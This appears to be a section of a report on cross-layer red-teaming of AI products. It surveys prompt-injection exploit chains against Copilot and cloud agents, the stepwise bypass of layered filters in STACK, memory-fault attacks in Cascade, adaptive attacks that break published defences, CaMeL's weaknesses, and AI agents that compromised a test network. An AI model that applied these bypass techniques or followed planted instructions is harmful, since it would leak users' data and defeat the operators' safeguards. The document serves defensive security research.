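| Case | What the designers had protected | Where the attack entered | What joined the layers | What the fix removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The model, with filters, confirmations and a restricted terminal | Two software flaws and instructions that hijacked the agent | Hijacking made the software flaws usable | Unknown, probably one or more links |
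| EchoLeak, 2025 | Incoming text, outgoing links and the sites that images could come from | An email from outside | Copilot read it together with private files, and an approved site relayed the data | Links; optional limits on outside messages come closer to the cause |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | The finished answer and the sites that images could come from | A link to Copilot's search page | Copilot obeyed text in the link, and the browser acted before the safeguard | This chain; details unknown |
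| AgentForger, 2026 | Sensitive actions, through the user's approval | A link to the agent builder | The same text gave instructions and changed the approval settings | Unknown |
| Video service, published 2025 | Unknown | A video file read by an outdated program | The program could reach the internal network | The known flaw and, through isolation, much of the cause |
| AgentCorruption, 2026 | Access to cloud resources, through credentials and roles | A chat message to a public agent | The agent could fetch its own credentials, which opened the other agents | Part of the cause, by narrowing the role; the entry is harder |

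Models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text, and this is the hardest cause to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. A designer who accepts this has to limit the damage outside the model. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) reports having already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, and traces them to a combination of private data, malicious text from outside and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of leak, even if the model still follows malicious instructions.

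This is why the repair of the video service is the best documented of the six. The developers made sure that an attacker would gain little from a flaw of this kind, rather than relying on finding every flaw in FFmpeg. An equivalent repair to Copilot would stop every approved site from fetching addresses for strangers.

### Would a test of the model have found them?

Testing only the model would not have found the flaw in the video service, because the attack never used the model. A routine scan for outdated software could have found it, so the case supports testing the neglected layers but doesn't show whether combining them helps.

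In both Copilot attacks, testers who examined only the model could have found that it follows instructions in outside text to put private data into a link. They would not have found a way to get the data out, since that depended on the browser and the approved sites. They might reasonably have reported a minor problem, since an employee would see an odd link and have to click it for the data to leak. Similarly, testers of an AgentCore agent could have found that it fetches any address a stranger suggests. Unless they ran the test on Amazon's real platform, the address would have led nowhere, and they would have had no reason to look at the default role.

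AgentForger is harder to classify. A tester who typed instructions into the builder would have seen it follow them, as intended. A cautious tester might have objected that it also turned off approvals when told to, but an employee is normally entitled to change that setting. The behaviour became dangerous because the instructions could come from someone else, and a test in which the tester always plays the employee cannot reveal that.

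A test of ChatGPT Agent's model alone would have found the hijacking but not the two software flaws. OpenAI already knew from its own figures that planted instructions sometimes worked. It had no published evidence that they could lead to remote control of the session, which the software flaws made possible. Nobody has said whether OpenAI's internal testers had seen either flaw before CAISI did.

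Separate specialists could probably have stopped most of the six attacks without a team that worked across layers. Web testers routinely look for cross-site request forgery and would probably have objected to a link that gives the builder orders. Varonis points out that flaws like the one in Bing have been known for more than a decade. There is direct evidence for AgentCorruption, because Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, had earlier examined the permissions that Amazon's starter toolkit creates automatically. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Unit 42 found that the permissions were too broad and gave one agent access to the memory and program files of others. A cloud specialist could find that without using a model, and narrowing the role would have limited the attack whatever the agent did.

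ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the six cases that directly shows the value of combining findings. Competent people examined the two software flaws, understood them and set them aside, and a separate software review could easily have ended there. The flaws might still have been repaired as a precaution, but the reviewers would have had little reason to call them urgent. The other five cases are better evidence that somebody should examine the layers around the model.

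### The exercises that found nothing

All six published cases are successful attacks, and there is no public count of the exercises that failed. The six could have come from 12 attempts, a success rate of one in two, or from 1,200, a rate of one in 200. They show that such attacks are possible in well-funded products, but a company cannot use them to estimate how likely its next exercise is to find one.

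Microsoft's red team has the largest collection, with more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many operations crossed layers or how many of those found nothing. They do report what share of operations looked for security problems and what share looked for harmful content. They also describe five findings in detail, and only the one from the video service involves an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI withheld the details of its own red teaming of prompt injection to avoid giving attackers a guide, which is understandable but leaves the same numbers unknown.

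Four of the six cases also came from outside researchers rather than the product owner's red team. They choose their targets, can abandon one that looks unpromising, and seldom publish how many hours they spent. Varonis and Zenity are security companies, so a dramatic attack with a memorable name is good advertising. A chain makes a better story than an outdated library, so chains are probably more common among published attacks than among all the flaws in AI products.

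Secrecy can also hide successes. A company that finds an attack chain before launch can fix it without telling anyone, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. The true number of successful attacks must therefore be higher than the published number, but the success rate remains unknown. To calculate it, somebody would have to report every exercise over a period, including those that found nothing, and list the layers examined, the time spent and the number of findings for each. Microsoft could publish this information for its 80 operations without describing any attack.

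## What have experiments on layered AI safeguards shown?

Laboratory experiments can show how often a combined attack works, because the researchers choose the target and count every attempt, whereas published attacks on products leave out the failures. Two recent studies, STACK and Cascade, attacked a safeguard pipeline, which is a model together with the filters that check its inputs and outputs. STACK measured the success rate of a complete attack that used only prompts. Cascade added a software flaw and a memory fault, but calculated its success rate instead of measuring it.

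### Breaking a pipeline one component at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline from publicly available models and then attacked it. The pipeline protected Qwen3-14B with an input filter that could block requests and an output filter that could block answers. The best of the six filters they tried was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, which they gave written instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained for filtering from the same base model.

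Because a filter can stop every attack by blocking everything, the team tuned each pipeline to refuse 15 per cent of a set of harmless queries. They consider this rate too high for most real products, so it favoured the defence. The set included harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake, so ordinary customers might have been refused less often.

The strongest of three existing attacks rewrites a harmful request with persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. The attacker could try 40 rewrites of each request and needed only one to work. An answer counted as harmful only if an AI judge gave it top marks for being both convincing and specific. On ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no innocent use, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against the model alone. With a filter added, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time against Llama Guard 4,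 13 per cent against ShieldGemma and never against Gemma 2.

A tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect defence. McKenzie and colleagues then attacked each component separately. They used the persuasive rewriting against the model again, and ran an automated search for text that made the input filter pass harmful requests in general. They then searched for text that had the same effect on the output filter, and got the model to include it in its answers. The combined attack succeeded on 71 per cent of ClearHarm. The computing cost about $1,000, not counting the money spent finding settings that worked.

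The 71 per cent comes from the best of four versions of the attack. The others did less well, although each of their parts worked when tested separately. The added text sometimes distracted the model into giving a less useful answer, so the combined attack was weaker than plain rewriting when there were no filters.

### Why it helps to know which component blocked a request

The 71 per cent figure applies to an attacker who can tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped each failed request. Suppose each filter lets through one candidate text in 1,000. An attacker who knows which filter blocked a request can get past the input filter first, keep the text that worked, and then start on the output filter, which takes about 2,000 tries in total. An attacker who learns only that the request failed has to find both texts at once, which takes about a million tries if the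 filters' mistakes are independent.

A designer who multiplies the two filters' miss rates therefore assumes that attackers cannot work on each filter separately. If attackers can, the effort of beating each filter adds up instead of multiplying. In EchoLeak, Aim Labs likewise got past Microsoft's barriers one after another.

McKenzie and colleagues propose making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks something. Response times can also reveal which component blocked a request, because a request that fails at the first filter is refused sooner. Sending every request through all the stages, even after one has blocked it, can hide this difference. Only blocked requests need the extra computing, so the total added should be small for a service with mostly honest users.

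These repairs don't stop an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute pipeline. The team developed another version of the attack on their own pipeline, which had a different filter model, and then used it on the Gemma 2 pipeline. It succeeded on 33 per cent of ClearHarm and cost about $30 in computing. To make such attacks harder, the team advises companies to train filters on private data and not to release the filters, or closely related models, to the public.

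The gap between the 71 and 33 per cent success rates can't be attributed solely to hiding which component blocked a request, because the less successful attack also had a much smaller budget and had to carry over to an unfamiliar filter. To save time, the team chose its best texts by testing them on the target's individual components, which a fully blind attacker couldn't do. The attack would also have failed against an output filter that checks an answer as the model writes it, because the misleading text came at the end. Many companies use such filters to avoid delays.

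*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the models were probably much smaller than those in commercial pipelines and that all the requests were in English. But the team found weaknesses in two commercial systems by attacking their components separately. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one method got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when another model could rephrase them. An automated search failed at first because the input filter blocked every candidate, leaving it nothing to improve on. It became useful only after people found a trick that sometimes worked. Anthropic had approved the experiments and would otherwise have banned the account.

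OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slower monitor that flagged the conversation only after the model had given a complete answer. The company then watched that user more closely, so an attacker who wanted more answers needed a new identity. The team found weaknesses in OpenAI's customer checks that let an attacker get one. Both companies fixed some of the problems.

The customer checks are the only part of this work clearly in another layer. A model and its filters can count as separate layers, but in STACK they were all language models and the whole attack arrived in a prompt. The main experiment shows that several barriers of the same kind can fail one at a time. It didn't test whether a flaw in the surrounding software would let a request skip a filter, or how hard such a flaw would be to find. Ordinary rewriting succeeded 99 per cent of the time without filters, which suggests that an attacker who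 could bypass both filters through the software would do better than STACK did and wouldn't need its two searches.

### Adding a software flaw and a memory fault

In *Cascade*, the attacker crashes the component that rewrites requests, corrupts the filter's copy of a request and then uses an ordinary jailbreak. The success rates of 57 to 77 per cent that Banerjee and colleagues calculated come from three ways of corrupting that copy:

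| Effect of the memory fault | Fault occurs | Filter passes the request | Jailbreak works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a suspicious word | 0.973 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.654 |
| Makes the filter ignore a suspicious word | 0.973 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.574 |
| Makes the filter fix on a random word | 0.973 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.750 |

The 0.973 comes from another group's research on memory faults. A third group's rate of 0.993 gives slightly higher products, up to 0.765. Banerjee and colleagues call the attack end-to-end, but they don't report running the whole chain or causing a memory fault in real hardware. For the memory fault, they cite a tool that alters a running model's values in software. The 65 per cent is therefore an estimate that assumes the published fault rate applies to this target.

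Treating the steps as independent is a minor problem. Whether or not the same requests tend to succeed at every step, rates of 0.973, 0.82 and 0.82 must give a combined rate between 61 and 82 per cent. Small samples add about as much uncertainty. The team tested the filter on 50 harmful requests, so a measured 82 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 69 and 90 per cent. The jailbreak's 82 per cent corresponds to 41 successes out of 50, though the paper's text gives it as 80 per cent.

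The steps missing from the calculation matter more. If crashing the rewriting component and getting a program onto the target's physical machine each succeeded half the time, the 65 per cent would fall to about 16 per cent. The fault also has to hit the right place while the request is in memory, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that this precision is hard to achieve in practice. The filter tests apparently used plain harmful requests, but in a real attack the filter would also read the text that the jailbreak adds.

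The answering model had only about one billion parameters. Finding a jailbreak took an average of two hours on four graphics processors and required access to the model's internal values, which companies usually keep secret. An attacker could develop jailbreaks on a public model and hope they carry over to the target, as in the less demanding version of STACK, but the 82 per cent figure doesn't measure how often that works.

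The filter tests, the most useful part of the study, show that a single wrong value in memory, if an attacker can cause it, usually makes a filter pass a harmful request. The random-word version worked best and requires the least precision. Training the filter on more harmful requests would probably not help, because the fault changes what the filter reads. Memory that detects its own errors, or separate machines for separate customers, would address the cause more directly.

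### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

STACK's jump from 0 to 71 per cent does not appear to be peculiar to one pipeline. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found similar jumps in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed new attacks for each defence.

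One of their methods was an automated search in which a language model generates an attack and uses the target's response to improve it, up to 800 times. They ran it against seven defences on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does office tasks while someone plants instructions in the material it reads. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses the same wording every time, and gives all figures as percentages.

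| Defence | Harmless tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
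| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the standard test and 96 per cent of the time with the search.

The paper's main finding, that most defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, depends on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, none of the seven defences failed that often, and spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate by more than a third. Still, the standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. A company that tested with only the standard attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

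The standard attack also had only one wording, while the search could try 800 and counted as successful if any of them worked. A company might notice hundreds of strange emails, but successful searches were usually much shorter, with a median of between 13 and 46 tries against Gemini, depending on the defence. An attacker with access to the same product could also practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that worked. Against the filters, the search had access to their decisions and also their confidence scores, which outsiders often can't see.

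People did even better than the search. The team held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its challenges matched cases the search had attacked. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of a program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

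Nasr and colleagues also report that combining filters did not stop their attacks, though they give no attack success rates for the combinations. Two of the filters roughly halved the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, so a company that combined several could make its product useless while it was still open to attack.

All of these attacks stayed within the defence's own layer, because they worked through text that the model read. When a cross-layer exercise finds a hole that a fixed set of prompts missed, the attackers may have succeeded because they could adapt rather than because they changed layers. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give adaptive attackers the same budget within one layer and across several, which none of the experiments described here does.

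### Protection built around the model

A designer can reply that these defences all depend on a model recognising an attack, and that a safer system would limit the damage when the model misses one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed on this principle. CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

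Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send some meeting notes to the address in a customer's email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, fetch the notes, send them.
2. A separate reading model extracts the address from the email. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything.
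3. An interpreter, an ordinary program that contains no AI model, runs the steps and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule about which notes may go to an address that came from an outsider's email.

If the email also contains a hidden order to send the payroll, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for that and the planning model never receives the order. The email can still supply a false address, which the policy is meant to catch. The planning step protects the program's control flow (the choice and order of actions), and the policies protect its data flow (the information those actions use).

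Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks, where the plan doesn't depend on anything the attacker can write. Five of the fourteen authors had also designed CaMeL, so the team wasn't neutral, but the reason is sound and others have since tested the system.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the two counted as successful in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as directed by a document, a case CaMeL's designers had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the injection.

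*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with attacks generated for the purpose, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Model | Harmless tasks done without defence | Harmless tasks done with CaMeL | Attacks that succeed without defence | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

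The protection is much stronger than that of the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but these agents completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks. The tradeoff looks poor for GPT-5.4-mini, which lost almost 25 points of usefulness to avoid a 7-point risk. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a successful attack could do.

### Why the plan costs so much

A CaMeL agent has to plan before it reads anything, so its plan must allow for the possibility that one document will make another necessary. An ordinary agent can read the first document and then fetch the second if it needs it. A CaMeL agent also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so someone has to document every tool.

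This is less of a problem for better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models tested, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

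Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. About half the steps in a typical plan were fallbacks that never ran. The team reports keeping up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this counts a task as done if any of five separately written plans completes it, so a user would need some way of knowing which plan to trust. With a single plan, the figure was 28 per cent.

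### Where CaMeL is still open to attack

Like a proof about software, CaMeL's guarantee depends on certain assumptions. If they hold, planted instructions cannot add actions to the plan. In 2026, researchers found several ways the assumptions can fail.

**Instructions come only from the user.** Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the text as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

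The researchers proved that this weakness is general. If agents can pass one another requests that include what they have read, and at least one reads untrusted material, then at least one possible user request will let that material change another agent's plan. The proof does not show how common such requests are. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own. All the remaining successful attacks crossed a boundary between agents in this way.

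Their repair gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses to put anything that came from a tool into the instructions. With the repair, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but the loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench grew by an average of 3.2 points. The lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence for the repair than the argument from its design, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

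Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker supplied false information to an existing action without adding a new one. Two additional checks, one comparing the screen with the page's code and the other using a second model's assessment, each failed against some attacks of this kind. Policies are little help here because a click at a given point on the screen can do different things.

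*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested office agents against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The CaMeL defence, run without its security policies, reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1 to 25.0 per cent. Some attacks still succeeded because the model that reads the data could extract the wrong values.

CaMeL depends on someone having written good policies. When Garby, Gordon and Sands switched off its policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Also with the checks off, two attacks succeeded on a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model had written a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the attacker's text still determined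 the agent's actions.

**CaMeL depends on its interpreter to keep accurate records.** The study of data injection found that CaMeL's published code lost track of where information came from when the reading model extracted it from a tool's results, so untrusted data could get past the policies. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter also misses some indirect influences, for example when untrusted text determines whether the program changes a value. Both faults are in the software that implements the design, as were most of the bugs in the formally verified servers. Programmers can correct both without changing the design.

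An attacker who reaches a layer below the interpreter could also alter the interpreter's records directly, as the memory fault in Cascade alters a filter's copy of a request, but none of these studies tested this attack.

The train fare attack would still work if the company rebuilt its office assistant with CaMeL. The plan would include a step for filing colleagues' expense claims, and the outsider's message would pass the interpreter's policy check on such claims because it is labelled "colleague". A policy that required the login check would stop the attack, but only someone who knew about the contact form would see the need for that policy.

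## Who should attack: one mixed team, separate specialists or AI systems?

To write a CaMeL policy that stops the train fare attack, somebody has to know both how the office assistant's mail gets its labels and what the website's contact form does. The company could put a model specialist and a web specialist on one team, or hire them separately and have someone compare their reports. It could also give the work to an AI agent, which has some knowledge of both subjects and may cost only a few hundred dollars.

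### The case for one team

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of computer security red teaming, and that teams should combine both kinds of expertise. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in a model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two doesn't imitate them realistically.

Sinha and colleagues also expect that extending computer security's institutions to AI would be quicker and cheaper than building new ones. Security testers work under written rules of engagement, which set the scope and limits of a test and protect the testers legally, and they have established procedures for reporting flaws. AI testers often have neither, and their tools are mostly research code that tests the model but leaves out much of the surrounding product. Computer security has expanded this way before, to cover the internet, cloud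 services and connected devices when each was new.

Majumdar and colleagues object that developers mostly test finished models, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out. They want attackers involved at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and they would include lawyers, managers and experts in the field where the system will be used. Retirement is easy to forget, but an organisation can keep relying on old beliefs about a system after replacing it. If the company swapped its office assistant for a cheaper one, the finance department might keep paying small claims unchecked because the old assistant had been reliable. A model specialist or a web specialist would have little reason to look for that problem.

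### The case for separate specialists

Sinha and colleagues describe and reject the opposing view that AI systems and ordinary software differ in kind, so each needs its own specialists. Supporters of this view want separate centres for coordinating reports of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They also worry that borrowing from computer security would give AI testing the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly.

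Sinha and colleagues accept many of the differences. A common software flaw comes from a specific mistake, such as a wrong setting, and a small change to the code often repairs it. A model's failure may come from particular training data whose effect appears only much later, and it can be hard to explain even after someone finds it. Many such failures have no known fix. But some faults in computer security can't be fixed either. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general repair, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers block the known attacks and add barriers that make new ones harder to carry out.

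This answer shows that security specialists can manage faults they can't fix, but it doesn't show that they can find faults in a model. In the STACK experiment, a generalist with a standard toolkit would probably have stopped when the existing attacks failed against the strongest filter. The people whose attack got through knew how to build a search against that kind of filter. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to learn from computer security, but they also concede that its practices may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

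### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides want somebody who understands models and somebody who understands software to examine the product, but they disagree, partly about how to spend a limited budget. Security testers usually clear away the easy flaws with standard tools before trying harder ones, because attackers also start with the easy ones. This favours breadth for the office assistant, whose designers have tested the model at length but have never looked at the website. For a filter meant to block help with biological weapons, a few people who know that kind of filter very well are probably more useful than another generalist, because an attacker might work on it for months.

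The two sides also disagree about who should receive a report and fix the fault. A software flaw usually has an owner who can issue a patch, but no single owner can remove a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, and other companies' models probably share it. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, but a separate centre for AI flaws and an existing security centre could have passed on the warning equally well. Majumdar and colleagues want AI disclosure centres that would tag each report so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports of flaws in its Llama 3.3 model. Sinha and colleagues would instead adapt the existing procedures by extending the deadlines before publication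 and adding a way to record an unfixable fault as a class, with each specific attack listed under it.

Separate reporting channels can hide how serious an exploit chain is. Suppose the mixed team that broke ChatGPT Agent, partly by using the product itself, had split its findings between two centres. One would have received two software flaws that seemed impossible to exploit, and the other would have received another way to hijack an agent. Neither report would have looked urgent. Whoever runs the channels, a chain needs to arrive as one report that names an owner for each link.

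Legal protection is also more important in a cross-layer exercise, because the attack may go beyond the product that the testers have permission to test. A researcher invited to test a company's assistant, for example, may have no permission to touch the mail provider's servers. Sinha and colleagues want the owner to set the scope in advance, protect testers who act in good faith, and let them publish after a waiting period. In return, the testers would stay within the agreed limits and report what they find. The usage policies of leading AI companies often give researchers no such protection.

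The main disagreement is whether specialists who work separately ever find the weaknesses where layers meet. Sinha and colleagues base their argument on how attackers behave and on the gap between the two research literatures. They don't cite a trial in which a mixed team and separate specialists attacked the same system with the same budget. Separate specialists could probably have stopped most of the published attacks on AI products, and ChatGPT Agent is a single case to the contrary.

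A company can get most of the benefits of both a mixed team and separate specialists without waiting for a trial to compare them. The specialists could work apart for the first week, so that each forms suspicions without hearing which parts a colleague considers safe. They would then pool their notes, and one person would look for flaws that combine. This takes a few meetings and some of one person's time, and it keeps the specialists' depth.

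### Appointing a critic

A company that cannot afford outsiders may tell an employee to argue against the design. Armies have done this for decades. Majumdar and colleagues describe a unit that Israeli military intelligence set up to challenge prevailing assumptions, after its analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The better-known "tenth man", who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees, is partly an invention of the film *World War Z*. The US Army teaches officers similar habits at a school in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. These examples show that armies consider appointed critics worth paying for, but they don't measure whether the critics improved any decision.

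*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person truly disagreed with the majority to groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The people who truly disagreed did more to stimulate original ideas in the others.

That result probably matters less for an exercise that ends in a working attack than for one on paper, where the proposer can dismiss a counterexample as far-fetched. In a discussion, a critic has an effect only if the others take the objection seriously, and they can easily discount someone they know is acting. But an attacker who files a false claim and receives £140 has shown that the attack works, whether or not anyone thinks the attacker was sincere.

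Sincerity may also affect how long a critic keeps looking for flaws. An employee who privately thinks the design is safe has little reason to continue after the hour set aside for objections. Karger and Schell attacked Multics for the Air Force, which already doubted the system's security. The Swedish students who read the same documents from different assigned perspectives found much the same defects. Someone who already doubts the design and works in a different layer is a better choice than an appointed critic.

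### AI systems as attackers

Most automated attackers of AI systems work mainly within one layer. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by the company Dreadnode, where the three work. A tester states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the answers and writes a report. Dheekonda and colleagues say this reduces weeks of work to hours. In their case study, attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, and nobody had to write code.

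The time saved is useful because testers can think about where to attack instead of assembling scripts. But the case study tested a model's refusals, which AI testers already examine more than any other part of a product. The agent can also attack systems of several agents and their tools, but someone still has to tell it that the contact form exists.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI agents on a much broader task. Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, has separate corporate, management and research sections and modern protections. Unlike AISI's earlier test network, it has no planted way in. The agents started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research section without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these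 two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in that title was not typical, given the 15.4-hour median.

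The conditions of the test differed from those in a real company in several ways:

| Condition | Probable effect on the attackers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public product |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
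| A fault in the router's settings let agents pose as machines inside the network | Easier, because they could skip the outer machines |
| The network had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems | Mixed, because these often give attackers a way in |
| The agents had no human guidance and a modest budget | Harder |

The most important difference from a real attack is probably that no one was defending the network. An agent that experiments on a network for 15 hours creates a lot of detectable activity, and a security team that noticed it could disconnect the agent. The result is therefore better evidence of what an agent can find than of whether it could carry out a real theft without being stopped.

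Finding weaknesses matters most to a red team. AISI reported that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. The work drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography, which usually takes more than one human specialist. This is some of the best evidence that an AI system can combine weaknesses from different specialties without help. But all of those specialties concern software. Zero Energy had no finance department with a rule about small claims, and an agent can't discover an office habit that nobody has written down or built into the test.

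At this price, a company might be able to afford to test a system in full after every repair, as Weissman wanted. Twelve runs at $168 each come to about $2,000, not counting the cost of building a realistic copy of the network and having people read the results. The company would also need access to a model that doesn't refuse the work.

AI attackers still miss many flaws. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

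### When proposer and attacker use the same model

Suppose the office assistant's designers ask a language model to list everything that can put a message in the mailbox, and the model leaves out the contact form. They then ask the same model to attack the design. In the miss-probability model, this is method A used twice, so the attack will probably miss the contact form too.

Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another, and reports substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would choose the same one a third of the time. For some pairs, agreement was almost complete. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same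 wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more closely correlated errors, which is a problem because a company would naturally choose the two best models available.

A larger group of AI models can find correct answers that the best single model misses, even when a majority vote does worse than that model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model and 84.3 per cent for a majority vote among the 15. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

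The last figure is the most relevant for an attacker. Nobody can tell which of 15 answers to a legal question to trust without knowing the law, but a proposed attack can be tested, so it is enough for one of the 15 models to find an attack that works. A company should therefore use several models as separate attackers and not let them vote on whether a design is safe.

The 98.4 per cent is still far from what independent models would achieve. If 15 models each got half the questions wrong independently, all of them would miss the same question about 3 times in 100,000. In the study, all the models missed the same question 1,600 times in 100,000. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses, and guessing right is easier on a multiple-choice test than in an attack.

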